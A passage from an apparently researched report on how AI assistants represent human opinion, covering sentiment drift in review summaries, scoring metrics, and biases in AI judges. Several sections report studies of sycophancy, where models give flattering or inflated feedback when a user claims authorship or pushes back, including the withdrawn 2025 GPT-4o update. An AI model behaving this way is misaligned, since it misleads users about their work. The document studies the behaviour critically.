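| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
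| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 21.2% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The most common change for every model was from positive to neutral, the opposite of what a simple positivity bias would produce. But for three of the four models, favourable and unfavourable changes nearly balanced out. Moves towards neutral were more consistent, making up about two-thirds to four-fifths of each model's changes. This pattern resembles score compression, but in words instead of numbers.

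The models may even have softened criticism more readily than praise. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned positive reviews into neutral summaries in 7.4 per cent of all cases, and negative reviews into neutral summaries in 3.9 per cent. If 75 per cent of the original reviews were positive and 15 per cent were negative, which would be fairly typical of Amazon, the model would have neutralised about one positive review in ten and one negative review in four. Results from news interviews, where the most common change for every model was from negative to neutral, also suggest that the pattern depends on the starting mix.

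Some of these changes may be errors by the classifier. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults and says they are returning it. GPT-4o mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but the summary seems fair, since someone who returns a tablet has presumably decided against it.

Telling Llama 3 8B not to alter the text's sentiment didn't solve the problem. The share of summaries that changed the tone went from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent. Newer models may do better, and combining many reviews into one summary might introduce different errors. A shopping assistant can limit the damage by showing, next to its summary, the share of customers who gave each star rating, since softer wording in the summary doesn't change those figures.

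## Praise for the user's own work

"Is it any good?" is harder to answer about a user's own story than about a film. Nobody has reviewed the story, so the assistant has no spread of opinion to report. The user also has a stake in the answer, which may hurt them or change what they do next. If the assistant calls the story "lovely and heartfelt" to be polite, the user can reasonably take this to mean that other people will like it.

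An assistant can still reflect human opinion faithfully by predicting what a specific group of readers would say. Asked about a user's short story, it might answer, "If ten members of a writing group read this without knowing who wrote it, I'd expect about seven to enjoy it. I'd expect fewer than one magazine editor in twenty to accept it, mostly because the ending comes too suddenly." The user could check the first prediction by showing the story to a writing group.

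Forecasts also make sycophancy easier to detect. Strangers' opinions of an anonymous story don't depend on who is asking, so the forecast shouldn't change when the user says "I wrote this", even if the tone does. A forecast of what the user's friends would say can reasonably change, because friends know who the author is and will probably be kinder.

### How feedback changes with what the user says

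In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the feedback had become more positive. The feedback often became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and it became more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

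Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from 2026. They ran it once without special instructions and once with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. This table shows how often the added sentence made the feedback more positive, leaving out ties:

| Sentence the user added | No special instructions | Instructions to be objective |
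|---|---|---|
| "I really like…" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote…" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write…" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike…" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A sentence with no effect would score about 50 per cent. The instructions roughly halved the effect of claiming authorship but made little difference when the user disliked the text. Authors who are hard on their own work may therefore get overly harsh feedback. Saying "I did not write this" had almost no effect, so an author who wants a franker opinion could present the work as someone else's.

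These percentages measure how often feedback became more positive, but not by how much. GPT-4o, which judged the feedback this time, may also have been responding to a warmer tone rather than a higher opinion of the work. Asking the model for a forecast each time would separate tone from opinion.

Larger and newer models may flatter less. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes GPT-4o as notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 for sycophancy and its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Both are general measures, so they don't show how these models respond to a user's own writing.

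What a user says about an author's record may also affect the evaluation. In *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a novelist describes asking Gemini 3 to grade the writing in their 450,000-word novel as if someone else had submitted it. The model gave it 87 out of 100. When the novelist added that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, the score fell to 35. Past rejections would help predict whether that publisher would accept the book, but the novelist had asked about the quality of the writing. The novelist ran each version only once, so this is only an illustration.

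### Where the flattery comes from

Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the human preferences that developers use in training. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

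Some of that agreement was probably deserved. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices and separated valid claims from doubtful ones. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three collections, by 11.5 and 15.1 percentage points in two of them. When nobody could verify the claim, the margins in those two fell to about eight or nine points, and the margin in the third became slightly negative. People therefore don't simply reward flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many cases of deserved agreement may learn to agree in general.

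Sycophancy may also begin before developers train a model on preferences. After learning to predict text, a model usually learns to imitate example answers, and only then learns from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage. By the end of the imitation stage, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. The tests covered factual questions, opinions and personal advice, so they don't show when models learn to overpraise a poem.

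Later training can make sycophancy much worse, wherever it begins. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

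An invented example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal and the users' ratings each score two replies to a weak short story out of ten:

| Reply | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if users' ratings count for 20% | Total if they count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Training favours the frank reply under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, although neither signal's score for either reply has changed.

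OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery, but its pre-launch checks did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, and it also made the problem harder to see.

Trying to make an assistant supportive carries a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write a grading guide for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, and the guide rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small Llama model trained with this guide agreed inappropriately about six percentage points more often than one trained with a guide that rewarded the opposite. The average gap across the 20 values they tested was only about three points, and they had chosen values likely to show an effect.

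An assistant's memory of a user can add to the pressure to please them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. An assistant that remembers how long someone has worked on a novel may judge it less reliably, even if it also knows what they enjoy reading.

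### Accuracy and approval

Developers have a commercial reason to worry that users will dislike a frank assistant. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Those who talked to the version instructed to be objective rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of five on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and trusted the assistant less. But when a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers in a separate test, the objective version finished with 81.9 per cent of its answers right and the ordinary one with 59.6 per cent.

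Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. They acknowledge that the objective version disagreed more but may also have sounded colder, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its honesty.

A second group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They asked one of the versions for feedback at least twice, then revised their drafts themselves. Another AI model graded the emails from 0 to 5. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final quality didn't differ detectably between versions, including two instructed to be sycophantic. People using the objective version added about 15 words to each email, compared with about nine for those using the ordinary version.

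Frank feedback therefore had no clear advantage for short, practical emails. It might matter more for a novel, which has many more ways to go wrong. The satisfaction and trust ratings came from the policy discussions, so they don't show how people react to frank criticism of their own writing.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers a measure of sycophancy closer to the question of praise. It used an automatic classifier to check, among other things, whether Claude's praise was in proportion to the merit of a person's ideas. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't, which should concern anyone who disputes an assistant's criticism of their work.

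These conversations were about decisions in people's lives, not creative work, but in one example a user wanted praise for their prose and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded with excessive flattery, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview replied that it had too little information to judge.

Measuring whether praise for a novel is proportionate would be harder, because the classifier would need an accurate estimate of the novel's quality. If the classifier overrated novels in the same way as the assistant, it would label inflated praise as fair. Comparing the assistant's forecasts with real readers' reactions would avoid this problem.

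### Missing the largest fault

An assistant can also mislead an author by failing to notice what is wrong. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) built a test from 326 very short stories. They made three damaged copies of each by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times, for a total of about 1,300 stories. They asked eight models to comment on the stories and to say "The text is perfect as-is" if they found no problems.

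GPT-4 rated about a quarter of the stories perfect, and 60 per cent of those were damaged. A random selection would have been 75 per cent damaged, so a perfect rating was only weak evidence that a story was undamaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated far fewer stories perfect, but about half of those were damaged too.

Human raters then scored a sample of the feedback from 0 to 1 on several questions:

| Question | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
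|---|---|---|
| Would the suggestions improve the story? | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Would they fix its biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Would they repair the planted damage? | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Most advice was sensible, but it often missed the main fault. Across all eight models, feedback addressed damage from repeated translation much more often than a missing or misplaced sentence. The models also gave poorer suggestions for the undamaged stories, which had less to fix.

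Asking models for the single biggest problem didn't help them find it. Their average score for finding it was 0.44 when the researchers asked for one problem, and 0.72 when they asked for a list covering several kinds of fault. A list gives a model more chances to include the right point, but the author then has to work out which point matters most.

The raters often disagreed about whether a story was perfect, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be differences of opinion. Because Rashkin and colleagues didn't vary who had supposedly written the stories, their test can't distinguish flattery from poor reading. All eight models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem through training, which is covered in "How a model can be trained to match human opinion".

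### When the stated author is an AI

Many people now write with AI help, and saying so can lower the rating a model gives the result. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) gave four models three children's stories in Italian, all written by ChatGPT, and told the models that the author was a human, an AI or both together. Asked whether a story could win a literary prize, the models gave an average rating of 3.09 out of five when told the author was human, 2.71 for a collaboration and 2.35 for an AI.

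Human readers can show the same prejudice, but less strongly. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 models whether passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, or GPT-4's attempts at the same styles better matched each style. Swapping the labels, so that GPT-4's passages appeared to be human-written and Queneau's AI-written, raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among models.

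If readers will know that AI wrote a story, a forecast of their opinions should include any penalty they apply for that. The size of the penalty is uncertain. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants that found a persistent penalty for creative writing labelled as AI-made, but Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed short fiction or would recommend it. Haverals and Martin's results suggest that a model relying on its own reaction would exaggerate the penalty.

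Without labels, the bias can reverse. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model strongly favoured AI-written stories, though people judged them similar in quality to human-written ones. An author who used AI may therefore get too low a score if they disclose it and too high a score if they don't.

Telling a model that it produced the work itself also raises the score it gives. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients, such as characters and events, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was about 0.4 points higher when a set was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled as another language model's, regardless of who had actually selected it. Someone who has just revised a story with an assistant might do better to ask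 for an evaluation in a new conversation.

### Beginners and false hope

There is a good case for encouraging beginners. A first story is weak evidence of what someone will write after years of practice, and harsh criticism may stop them from practicing. Rashkin and colleagues list overly harsh feedback among the risks of using AI with students. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also uses a rubric that measures praise partly against expected competence, so praise that suits a beginner might be excessive for a professional.

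But false hope can waste an author's time. Suppose a novel has a 1 per cent chance of an offer from each literary agent, and an assistant's enthusiasm leads the author to expect 20 per cent. An author who writes to 30 agents will then expect about six offers, but if the agents decide independently, there is a 74 per cent chance of getting none. The author may lose a year they could have spent revising the book or writing a better one.

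Constant praise also harms beginners who are unusually good. If ten drafts in every hundred are ready to submit, and an assistant praises all ten along with 72 of the other 90, a praised draft has only a 12 per cent chance of being ready, barely more than the 10 per cent it had before. A beginner who has written an excellent draft can't tell that the praise is deserved.

An assistant can encourage someone without changing its forecast. It can begin with what works, suggest one improvement at a time and name readers who are likely to enjoy the piece. The earlier poetry study found that ordinary readers and magazine editors can favour different poems. An assistant might therefore truthfully tell a beginner that most readers would probably enjoy their poem but an editor would probably reject it. Someone who writes only for pleasure may not want to hear about editors, and the assistant needn't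 mention them unless the user asks about publication.

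## How closeness to human opinion can be measured

The way a researcher measures the gap can change which of two assistants looks closer to human opinion. Viewers of the invented film with two peaks gave it one, two, three, four and five stars in shares of 30, 10, 10, 15 and 35 per cent, for a mean of 3.15. If one assistant predicts three stars from everybody, its mean is only 0.15 stars too low. If another predicts shares of 5, 5, 15, 35 and 40 per cent, its mean is 4.00, which is 0.85 stars too high. A researcher who checked only the mean would therefore prefer the first assistant.

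### Distances between two sets of shares

Total variation distance is the smallest share of ratings that someone would have to change to turn one set of shares into the other:

total variation = ½ Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|

Here *pₖ* is the share of viewers who gave *k* stars and *qₖ* is the predicted share. The result is ½ × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.90 + 0.15 + 0.35) = 0.90 for "always three" and 0.30 for the favourable prediction, where 1 is the worst possible result.

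Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them, *mₖ* = (*pₖ* + *qₖ*)/2:

divergence = ½ Σ *pₖ* log₂(*pₖ*/*mₖ*) + ½ Σ *qₖ* log₂(*qₖ*/*mₖ*)

It also runs from 0 to 1. Some researchers use a different logarithm or take the square root, so published figures aren't always comparable. For "always three", the formula gives 0.76, but the version used in *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) would give 0.72.

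Neither measure accounts for the order of the star ratings. If everyone gives a film five stars, a prediction that everyone will give it four is nearly right, and a prediction that everyone will give it one is as wrong as possible. Yet both predictions get the worst score, 1, on each measure.

Wasserstein distance does respect the order. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In the five-star example, the distance is 1 for the prediction of four stars and 4 for the prediction of one. On a rating scale, the calculation is simple:

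Wasserstein distance = Σ |*Pₖ* − *Qₖ*|

*Pₖ* and *Qₖ* are the actual and predicted shares of viewers who gave *k* stars or fewer. For the film with two peaks, the actual running totals from one to four stars are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.65, and those for "always three" are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both reach 1 at five stars, so the gaps add up to 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 1.55 stars.

The table adds a third prediction, from an assistant that knows nothing about the film and gives every rating an equal share:

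| Prediction | Error in the mean | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| Favourable (5, 5, 15, 35, 40 per cent) | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Equal shares | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

By all three distances, the favourable prediction is closer to human opinion than "always three", whereas comparing means gives the opposite result. The distances can also rank predictions differently from one another. Suppose one prediction wrongly moves 20 per cent of viewers from five stars to one, and another moves 30 per cent from five stars to four. The first is closer by total variation (0.20 against 0.30), but the second is closer by Wasserstein distance (0.30 against 0.80). Wasserstein distance is the better guide for star ratings, since confusing a rave with a pan is worse than confusing a rave with mild praise. Leonardelli,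 Casola and colleagues (2025) organised a competition to predict human disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, and also used Wasserstein distance for rating scales. For yes-or-no labels, they used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation.

The equal-shares prediction does best in the table because viewers' opinions of this film happen to be widely spread. An uninformed guess can score well in real data too. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the opinion shares stated by a language model, OLMo 3.1, with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. The model's answers for Mongolia were the second closest, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the Mongolian survey answers being spread almost evenly over the options, so that a vague guess fitted them well.

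Testing an assistant on many works exposes this kind of guess. In the earlier example, 85 per cent of viewers gave the film three stars and 15 per cent gave it four. By Wasserstein distance, a prediction of equal shares for every rating is 1.05 stars from the real ratings, while a prediction that everyone gives three stars is 0.15 away. An assistant has to predict the ratings of both films well to show that it knows which one divides people.

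### Scoring predictions against single ratings

These distances assume that the tester knows the true shares, but many works have only three or four reviews. If the tester picked four viewers of the film with two peaks at random, even a prediction that matched the true shares exactly would have an average total variation distance of 0.40 from their ratings. That is larger than the distance between the favourable prediction and the whole audience's ratings. With 100 viewers, the average would fall to about 0.08.

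When each film has only one review, a wrong prediction can score better on these distances than the correct one. The Wasserstein distance between "always three" and one random viewer's rating averages 1.55 stars. The average is about 1.86 for a prediction that gives the exact shares, because a spread-out prediction is always partly wrong about any one person. A developer who selected assistants this way would favour those that hid disagreement.

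Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule gives a prediction a penalty after each rating arrives. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) defines a rule as proper if predicting the true shares gives the lowest average penalty. Two examples are the Brier score, used earlier for conference decisions, and the log score, which is −ln *q*, where *q* is the share predicted for the rating the viewer gave.

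Like total variation, the log score ignores the order of the stars. The favourable prediction gave one and two stars 5 per cent each, so either rating earns a penalty of 3.00. The ranked probability score takes the order into account by applying the Brier score to the running totals:

ranked probability score = Σ (*Qₖ* − *oₖ*)²

The sum runs from one to four stars, and *oₖ* is 1 if the viewer gave *k* stars or fewer and 0 otherwise. The favourable prediction has running totals of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60. If a viewer gives five stars, every *oₖ* is 0 and the penalty is 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.60² = 0.44. The penalty is 1.54 for a two-star rating and 2.44 for a one-star rating.

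These are the average penalties over all the film's viewers:

| Prediction | Log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Always three | Infinite | 1.55 |
| Favourable | 1.87 | 1.15 |
| Equal shares | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| The exact shares | 1.47 | 0.93 |

The exact shares now have the lowest penalty under both rules. Their penalty isn't zero, because nobody can know which viewer will come next. No prediction could do better than 0.93 on average, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.93 matters more than it seems to. "Always three" has an infinite log score because it gave zero probability to most of the actual ratings. Developers who use the log score usually forbid predictions of exactly zero, a precaution the ranked probability score doesn't need.

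Single ratings are still noisy, but the noise no longer biases the comparison toward one kind of prediction, and its effect shrinks as the tester adds more works. A tester can learn which of two assistants predicts opinion better from a thousand films with four reviews each, even though four reviews give little information about any one film. Lyu and colleagues apply the ranked probability score to individual ratings for this kind of data.

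The tester should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which switching scoring rules changed the ranking of competing models, even though a perfect prediction would score best on average under any proper rule.

### Three ways to get shares from a model

An assistant usually gives one answer, so a tester has to find out how likely it was to give each possible answer. One way is to read the model's token probabilities. Before a language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it could write. If the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, the probabilities of the five digits show how likely the model is to give each rating. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that researchers can't read people's choice probabilities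 this way and have to estimate them from repeated answers.

The companies behind commercial models usually reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, if any. That may be enough when the answer is one of five digits, but not when there is a long list of possible answers. Models that reason in writing before they answer are also harder to measure, because the probabilities depend on that reasoning. A tester would have to repeat the whole process many times.

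Repeating the question and counting the answers works with any model, but it is slow and the answers may hardly vary. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 for flight destinations from one airport. Asking for a single choice many times gave almost no variety, even at a setting that makes answers more random. Asking once for the whole distribution gave a much more varied one.

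That third method, asking the model to state the shares, is also the most natural for an assistant that reports the spread of opinion. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared it with the alternatives. Two of their three datasets came from existing opinion surveys. For the third dataset, they showed 346 people summaries of books from a list of 235 and asked how likely they were to read each one. The models then predicted the answers of groups such as men, women, Democrats and Republicans.

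Here are the average total variation distances for GPT-4 over all three datasets, with some comparisons:

| Source of the shares | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states the shares | 0.229 |
| GPT-4 writes a sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4's token probabilities | 0.550 |
| 30 random draws from the real answers | 0.115 |

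GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share because they were concentrated on one or two options. The last row shows how much of the error in the 30-answer sequences could come from their length alone. Meister and colleagues also told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to flip it. The token probabilities didn't match the stated bias, although the models could describe it correctly.

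People who tried to guess the same opinions did slightly worse than GPT-4, with an average distance of 0.250 on the book data and one of the surveys, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, since nobody would accept people's guesses as a replacement for a survey. The models also relied on stereotypes about readers. When told only to answer as Democrats, they gave an average 25 per cent chance of being "very likely" to read a book, but only 12 per cent of real Democrats' answers were "very likely".

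Newer results mostly support the finding that models describe opinion better than they imitate it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated shares tended to be more accurate than repeated answers on nine tasks, except for models built to simulate human behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same three data sources as Meister and colleagues. They measured spread with an entropy score that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every answer is equally common. People's answers averaged 0.75, the models' stated shares 0.85 and their token probabilities 0.32. Stated shares therefore slightly overstated disagreement, while token probabilities understated it by more than half.

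The two methods can also disagree about which opinion is the most common. Liu and colleagues tested three of the models on a larger international survey and found that the most likely answer differed between the methods for 37 per cent of questions. For example, an assistant might correctly state that most readers would enjoy a novel, but usually say "no" when asked to answer as a reader whether they enjoyed it.

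Liu and colleagues respond by mixing the two sets of shares. Across the six models, this raised the match with the model's own most likely answer from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, but increased the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture makes sense for someone who wants to know how a simulated audience will behave. But an assistant that tells users how opinion is divided gives them the stated shares, and the better match would not justify making those less accurate. The best test therefore obtains the shares in the same way the assistant will give them to users. If the assistant replies in words, another option is the method from the consumer surveys, which converts written answers into shares.

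### When an AI seems to agree with people better than people do

An assistant that gives verdicts needs a different test, which compares its single score with people's scores. Comparing an AI with an average can make it look better than it is, as the earlier example of managers rating business advice showed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* corrects for this by holding out one human rater at a time and comparing that person's score with the median of the others' scores.

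Comparing individual raters, as well as the model, with a median rating can change whether the model appears to outperform people. Nine students rated the readability of pieces of computer code, and their agreement with one another was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha. Mistral Large's agreement with the students' median was 0.28, which made it appear to beat them. But a held-out student's agreement with the median of the other eight was 0.40.

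The study's low-consensus items also give the misleading impression that GPT-4-turbo understood hard cases better than people did. On summaries of code where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while a held-out person's was close to zero. The researchers had chosen these summaries because the raters disagreed about them. Some of that disagreement was due to chance, and it lowered the raters' measured agreement without affecting GPT-4-turbo's.

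To check, the researchers put a person in the AI's place. They used two raters to decide which summaries were disputed, then compared the third rater with them. The third rater "beat" the other two by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. The apparent advantage on disputed items is therefore no evidence of superhuman judgment. Someone who selected films on which two critics disagreed would get the same effect with any third critic.

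Across all items, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also agreed with the median significantly less than a held-out person did on every criterion.

For testers who want a single figure, the study proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for an evaluator that picks scores at random, in the proportions people use, and 1 for one that comes as close to individual raters as they come to one another. Each item gets a weight equal to the random evaluator's average distance from the raters minus the raters' average distance from one another, or zero if that is negative. In the study's own example, all five scores are equally common overall and an AI gives a 4 to each of the first two items:

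| Human scores | Distance between people | Random evaluator's distance | AI's distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | Not needed | 0 |

The AI improves on the random evaluator by 1.00 for each item, while people improve on it by 2.00 for the first item and 0.67 for the second. The AI's score is (2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60.

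This is a sensible way to score verdicts, because it gives them the most weight where people agree. But it can't test whether an assistant knows that a work divides people. The film with two peaks is the one for which a report of the spread is most useful, yet with the same random evaluator it would have a weight of zero. Two of its viewers differ by 1.86 stars on average, while the random evaluator differs from a viewer by only 1.77.

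### Agreement among AI judges

Testing against people is expensive, so it is tempting to ask several AI models and trust them when they agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, checked whether this is safe. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

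| Criterion | Two people | Two AI models | A person and an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer did what was asked | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did. But they agreed with people only 58 and 66 per cent as much as people agreed with one another, so models can share a standard that people don't. On the third criterion, which raters could check against the request, the figure was 88 per cent.

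Combining more models helped, but only to a limited extent. As with people's ratings, averaging doesn't remove what the models have in common. The published figures imply that one model's scores for acceptable language correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, and that the average of all five models reached about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that the average of an unlimited number of similar models would reach the equivalent of about 0.40. One held-out person reached 0.43. On the checkable criterion, the average of two models did slightly better than a person.

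The gap was large in Bengali and almost absent in Telugu, so the exact percentages may not carry over to English, let alone to novels. The comparison still suggests that if five assistants all call a film a masterpiece, their agreement may be closer to one opinion repeated than to five critics agreeing.

### How fairly a written answer covers opinion

Most answers about a work describe opinion in sentences rather than percentages, and an assistant can quote the right percentages but devote the rest of its answer to one side. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses two measures of how evenly a summary covers positive, neutral and negative reviews. A separate language model estimates the probability that each review supports each sentence of the summary. A review's coverage is the average of its probabilities across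 all the sentences.

The first measure, Equal Coverage, compares the average coverage of each group of reviews with the average for all of the product's reviews. It then averages the sizes of these gaps over the groups, so a score of 0 means that all groups are covered equally. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has six positive reviews with a coverage of 0.40 each and two negative ones with 0.20 each. The average for all eight is 0.35, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.15 and Equal Coverage is 0.10.

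Each review counts equally under this standard, so a larger group should get more of the summary. A summary that gave two hostile customers as much space as six happy ones would score badly, so the measure can detect false balance as well as neglect of the minority.

Coverage Parity measures consistent lean across many products. It averages each group's gaps over all the products before taking absolute values, so opposite errors cancel. If a second vacuum cleaner also had six positive reviews and two negative ones, but with coverages of 0.30 and 0.50, its Equal Coverage would also be 0.10. Coverage Parity for the pair would be a perfect 0, even though both summaries were lopsided.

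On Amazon reviews, with eight reviews per product, three small open models had Equal Coverage scores of about 8 percentage points and Coverage Parity scores of 2 to 3. Most of the imbalance therefore went in different directions for different products, and checking only for an overall lean would have missed it.

Groups based on star ratings don't capture every kind of minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, and had models summarise them. It treated two groups as minorities: people who believed most Americans disagreed with them, and people whose answers a program classified as unusual in content. The summaries represented both groups less well than everyone else, by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For randomly chosen groups, the difference was at most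 0.002.

The people who felt isolated in their views and the people who were actually unusual hardly overlapped. One person who felt isolated had written something ordinary, that the effects of tariffs were uncertain. Another was unusual in using AI to help ferment kombucha but didn't realize it. For reviews of a novel, a tester would similarly have to choose between readers who gave an unpopular rating and readers who gave a common rating for an uncommon reason. An assistant could cover one group well and miss the other.

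Both of these studies rely on AI to measure coverage. In the second, general-purpose models' ratings of the summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. The researchers trained a specialised model that reached about 0.48 on average and used it to compare the minorities with everyone else. That correlation is high enough to detect a consistent gap over many opinions, but not to certify that a single summary is fair.

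### Designing a sound test

A test of whether an assistant reflects opinion should first name the reference population, such as adults who watched a film in an American cinema. The tester could then invite a random sample of them to rate it, which avoids most of the distortion from relying on people who choose to post. With 100 ratings for each of 200 films, the tester could measure the distance between the assistant's ratings and the sample's reasonably well for each film, and use the ranked probability score for the overall comparison.

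The test should use films released after the assistant's training ended, with web search turned off. Otherwise, the assistant may repeat ratings it has seen, and the test will measure memory. The assistant can learn little about a new film from its title alone, so the tester could supply the film itself, or a screenplay if the assistant can't process video. A separate test with search turned on could check whether the assistant summarises published opinion accurately, which is closer to what most users need.

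The tester should then report results within each film separately from results across films. The within-film results show how close the predicted shares are to the real ones. Across films, the correlation between predicted and actual means shows how well the assistant predicts which films are more popular, and the correlation between predicted and actual spreads shows how well it predicts which ones divide people more. Gemini's mixed results in the consumer surveys showed that both kinds of result are necessary.

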